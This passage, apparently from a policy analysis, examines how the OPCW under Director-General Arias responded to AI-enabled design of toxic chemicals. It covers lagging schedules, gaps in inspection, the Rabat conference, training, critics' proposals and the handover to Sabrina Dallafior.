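Even so, the novichok decision was slow. It came in November 2019, more than 20 months after the attack in March 2018, though Aziz puts the delay at almost 17 months. It took that long even though the chemicals belonged to a known family and the attack had drawn attention around the world. AI programs can suggest thousands of candidate poisons in a day, and states could never list them all. Trying might also be unwise, because the schedules are public and a list of promising new poisons would interest attackers.

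Arias also cited the five-yearly Review Conferences and the Scientific Advisory Board, and said such mechanisms had "proven effective" at keeping the Convention fit for purpose. That assessment was generous, since the 2023 conference had failed to agree on a final document and the Board can only advise.

### The gap between the ban and the inspections

The legal ban is in better shape than the schedules, because the general purpose criterion already covers poisons designed by AI.

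Arias applied this rule in early 2026, in a case that did not involve AI. Five European governments had concluded that someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin that is not on the schedules. According to the OPCW text of his March speech, Arias replied to them that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon, "regardless of its origin or method of production". The rule therefore applied whether the toxin came from an animal or a laboratory. By the same reasoning, it would also apply to a toxic chemical designed by a computer program if someone used it to kill or harm people.

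But the governments identified that toxin by analysing samples from Navalny's body. A new AI-designed poison might well be discovered the same way, after someone had used it. Routine inspections would not find a small laboratory secretly making an unlisted chemical. A state can request an inspection of such a laboratory, but it would first have to suspect that the laboratory existed.

This gap existed before AI. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, an article for chemists, gives the example of a common industrial gas that attackers can use as a weapon but is not on any schedule. AI could widen the gap by adding chemicals that nobody has thought to look for.

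Arias came closest to describing the problem in his November 2025 speech to the States Parties. He began with riot control agents, which states must declare but which are not subject to regular inspection. He then warned that scientific progress now allowed people to develop and produce toxic chemicals "without any verification by the Secretariat", according to the OPCW text. He called this a new risk and urged governments to treat it as a priority.

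Later in the speech he gave synthetic opioids as an example. He said new technologies had made them faster, easier and cheaper to produce, and that this "poses a threat to the verification regime". He did not single out AI or give any figures. The example is still useful because these drugs are already well known, so nobody needs AI to invent them. If dangerous chemicals become easy to make outside declared industry, governments learn less about who has them by inspecting declared industry.

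States had already decided in 2021 that law enforcement use of aerosolized chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as these drugs, was inconsistent with the Convention. This limits what governments may do with the drugs, but it does not help inspectors find out who is making them.

National laws could cover some of what inspectors miss, since police can investigate a private laboratory that the OPCW would never visit. But Arias reported that 62 States Parties had no law to carry out the Convention, or only a partial one. Three countries had completed theirs in the previous year, and at that rate the others would need about twenty years. The Secretariat was examining whether AI could help review draft laws, according to the OPCW note on its Shanghai workshop. This modest use of AI would perhaps be valuable, because the gaps in national law are already known.

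### What he put before governments

Arias's largest event on AI was a conference in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024, which the OPCW organised with Morocco. The OPCW (2024) and Morocco's national authority reported 200 attendees. Arias said "over 160" in Brussels three weeks later, and the AI working group wrote 190 in the OPCW report. They may have counted different groups. In all three accounts, 46 States Parties took part, which is less than a quarter of the membership.

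The OPCW (2024) announced that Germany gave €65,000 for the conference. Stickings reported that China, Qatar, South Korea and Spain would also help pay, so countries from more than one political camp were interested in the subject.

According to the OPCW invitation, the conference's official aim was to improve understanding of AI. Schieb had hoped for more, including guidance on how to organise the work and the basis for "a programme of action". Participants called for research, training and responsible governance, and recognised that terrorists might misuse AI. The Secretariat promised to share with all member states any AI technology it developed within its mandate. Governments took on no new obligations. Arias said the conference had affirmed that AI would bring "significant conceptual and practical changes" to how states carry out the Convention, but it did not decide what those changes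 should be.

Governments also agreed to discuss emerging technologies regularly. The Executive Council had made them a standing agenda item by October 2024, and the annual conference of all States Parties had done the same by November 2025. A Director-General therefore no longer needs a special occasion to raise AI, and governments can respond at these regular meetings.

Schieb thought they should use it to debate the Scientific Advisory Board's advice rather than just take note of its reports, and to develop guidance where necessary through the OPCW's decision-making bodies. In March 2026, when Schieb was chairing the Council, the European Union (2026) used the agenda item to welcome the work of the Board and the Secretariat on AI, in a statement joined by thirteen other countries. But there is no clear public record that the Council or the annual conference made any binding decision about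 the misuse of AI before Arias left.

Arias politely encouraged governments to go further. In November 2025 he asked them to make "full use" of the agenda item and to prepare "any decisions deemed appropriate when needed". His main speeches on AI contain no specific proposal for governments to accept or reject, such as a plan for finding unlisted chemicals.

### Training and money

From 17 to 20 June 2025, the Secretariat and China held a workshop in Shanghai for 39 participants from 28 States Parties. It was the Secretariat's first training programme on AI for member states. The participants heard 13 presentations, visited a chemical industry park and a university, and saw a demonstration of an online tool that plans how to make chemicals.

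Participants worried about data privacy, a widening technology divide and differences between national rules on AI. They recommended that the OPCW consider using AI in its own work, and stressed the need for AI guidelines in line with the Convention. These views were their own and did not commit their governments.

The Secretariat planned to hold annual AI training for developing countries and those with economies in transition, and to add an AI module to other relevant courses. It also promised to pay particular attention to African states. The training could help officials recognise a suspicious order or write a better law, though it cannot close the gap in inspections. It also gives more countries a reason to take part. A government with few AI specialists may have little to say about rules for AI until it learns about the technology.

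Arias repeatedly said that all this depended on money. In Brussels he warned that "no countermeasures can be adopted" if the OPCW lacked people, funds and equipment. A year later he told the States Parties that the organisation's ability to respond to emerging technologies would depend on resources. The draft budget before them included a post for a biochemistry specialist as well as the AI post. The Secretariat also asked for voluntary contributions to its AI training.

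The same budget provided for industry inspections to rise from 210 in 2026 to 241 in 2027, but inspectors would still visit declared industrial sites.

### What critics wanted

Aziz goes further than the other critics, arguing that the Convention relies on controlling materials and facilities while AI is moving the risk to algorithms, data and models. Someone can design a toxic chemical on a computer anywhere, with no laboratory or other site for an inspector to visit. She wants the Convention to govern AI tools for designing and making chemicals as well as the chemicals.

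She goes too far when she writes that AI could create chemicals "beyond the scope" of the Convention. The general purpose criterion covers them, and she acknowledges that Article I would in principle cover the use of AI to develop a chemical weapon. Her stronger point is that the ban on developing chemical weapons applies to work on a computer, but nobody routinely checks that work.

Arias did not answer this argument directly, but his view that production remained difficult suggests that a treaty about physical things can still catch people when they try to make the chemical. He expected AI to make production easier too, which would weaken this reply.

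Aziz does not explain how anyone would inspect a model. Inspectors can count containers and seal equipment, but a model is a file that people can copy. Putting models under the Convention's inspection system would probably require the kind of substantive amendment that Arias thought extremely difficult. Checks by the companies that offer these tools are a more realistic start.

The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic group that studies chemical and biological weapons, was more concerned about why people might want such weapons. Ghionis and Lele (2024), in *Keeping Pace with Advances in AI and Converging Technologies*, asked governments to consider four dangers:

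- AI could make chemical weapons seem more useful.
- It could help people get round existing controls.
- It could blur the line between permitted and prohibited activities.
- Differences in how countries use AI could weaken their shared commitment to the ban.

A year later, Ghionis (2025) added in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention* that AI might affect radicalisation, planning and the use of disinformation to hide who was responsible for an attack.

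This is a good criticism of a debate that has mostly been about laboratories. A government that could already make chemical weapons might decide to do so because AI could make an attack more precise or easier to deny. According to Germany, speakers at the Berlin conference were similarly concerned that states in particular might see a strategic advantage in using AI to develop chemical weapons. They thought the costs and hazards were still high for other groups. But the four dangers are questions to investigate, and neither statement includes evidence that AI has changed any government's mind.

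Arias had warned about disinformation, and in Berlin he said that AI was helping to erode the disarmament system. His reminder about the 2021 decision also concerned the line between law enforcement and chemical warfare, but he did not connect it with AI. He said much less about how AI might change a government's reasons for wanting chemical weapons, and the technical questions he gave the working group did not cover this.

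Ghionis and Lele also proposed stronger verification, a review of the OPCW's partnerships with industry, and workshops with civil society on specific problems. In 2025 Ghionis asked states to pay for joint work through voluntary contributions. The working group later recommended closer contact with companies and non-governmental organisations, which partly meets these requests. There is no clear public record of Arias responding to the request for funds.

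In the AiXist consortium's *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) said the risks were advancing faster than oversight could adapt. They called on States Parties to develop international norms on the permissible uses of AI in chemical industries and to support transparency about military and autonomous AI systems. They also called for a structured, funded role for civil society.

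Their statement supports the claim about speed mainly with a list of conferences and projects, which shows that people were paying attention to AI but not how quickly the danger was growing. The slow changes to the schedules are better evidence. Kiyaei and Roul also wanted AI tools and findings to be shared more openly. This could help poorer countries, but some of the tools could also help an attacker, so the OPCW would have to choose carefully what to share.

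Arias agreed with them about using AI in verification, and the promise made in Rabat to share technology partly met their request for openness. The OPCW lacked a mandate on rules for industry. States could give it one, but Arias did not publicly press them to.

### What passed to Sabrina Dallafior

Before she succeeded Arias, Sabrina Dallafior was Switzerland's ambassador to Finland, according to China Daily. She is the first woman and the first Swiss citizen to lead the OPCW, and states chose her from eleven candidates, Okaz reported.

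The working group's report gave her plenty of advice she could follow without amending the treaty. It recommended that the OPCW keep monitoring AI through regular staff assessments, expert meetings or small groups within the Scientific Advisory Board. It also recommended following automated laboratories especially closely and running exercises to explore how people might use them. Continued monitoring matters because the group's mandate has ended, and the group warned that no single assessment could remain sufficient.

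It also called for the Secretariat to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning how to make chemicals, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without a check on their identity or purpose. The Secretariat would explain the Convention to these companies, encourage them to adopt safeguards, and seek partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals.

This is the group's most practical answer to the problem Aziz describes. A company may notice unusual requests that inspectors would never see. But the OPCW cannot force companies to cooperate. And when people run a freely available program on their own computers, its developer may not see their requests either.

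The group therefore proposed that the OPCW work with national experts on a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of requests or someone buying toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. Many of these signs would also appear in innocent research, so the group recommended training officials to interpret them. It also recommended partnerships between countries with advanced AI skills and countries still developing them.

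Arias gave the Board formal written replies in 2022 and 2023, but there is no clear public record of a similar response to the AI report. He told the Executive Council that the report was "a relevant document" and that he hoped members would find it useful.

As of early December 2026, there is no clear public record of Dallafior's own plans for AI. If she has the staff and money, she can start much of the outreach and monitoring without a new treaty decision. Any change to the Convention or its schedules still needs the states' agreement, and their next Review Conference is due in about 2028, during her first term.
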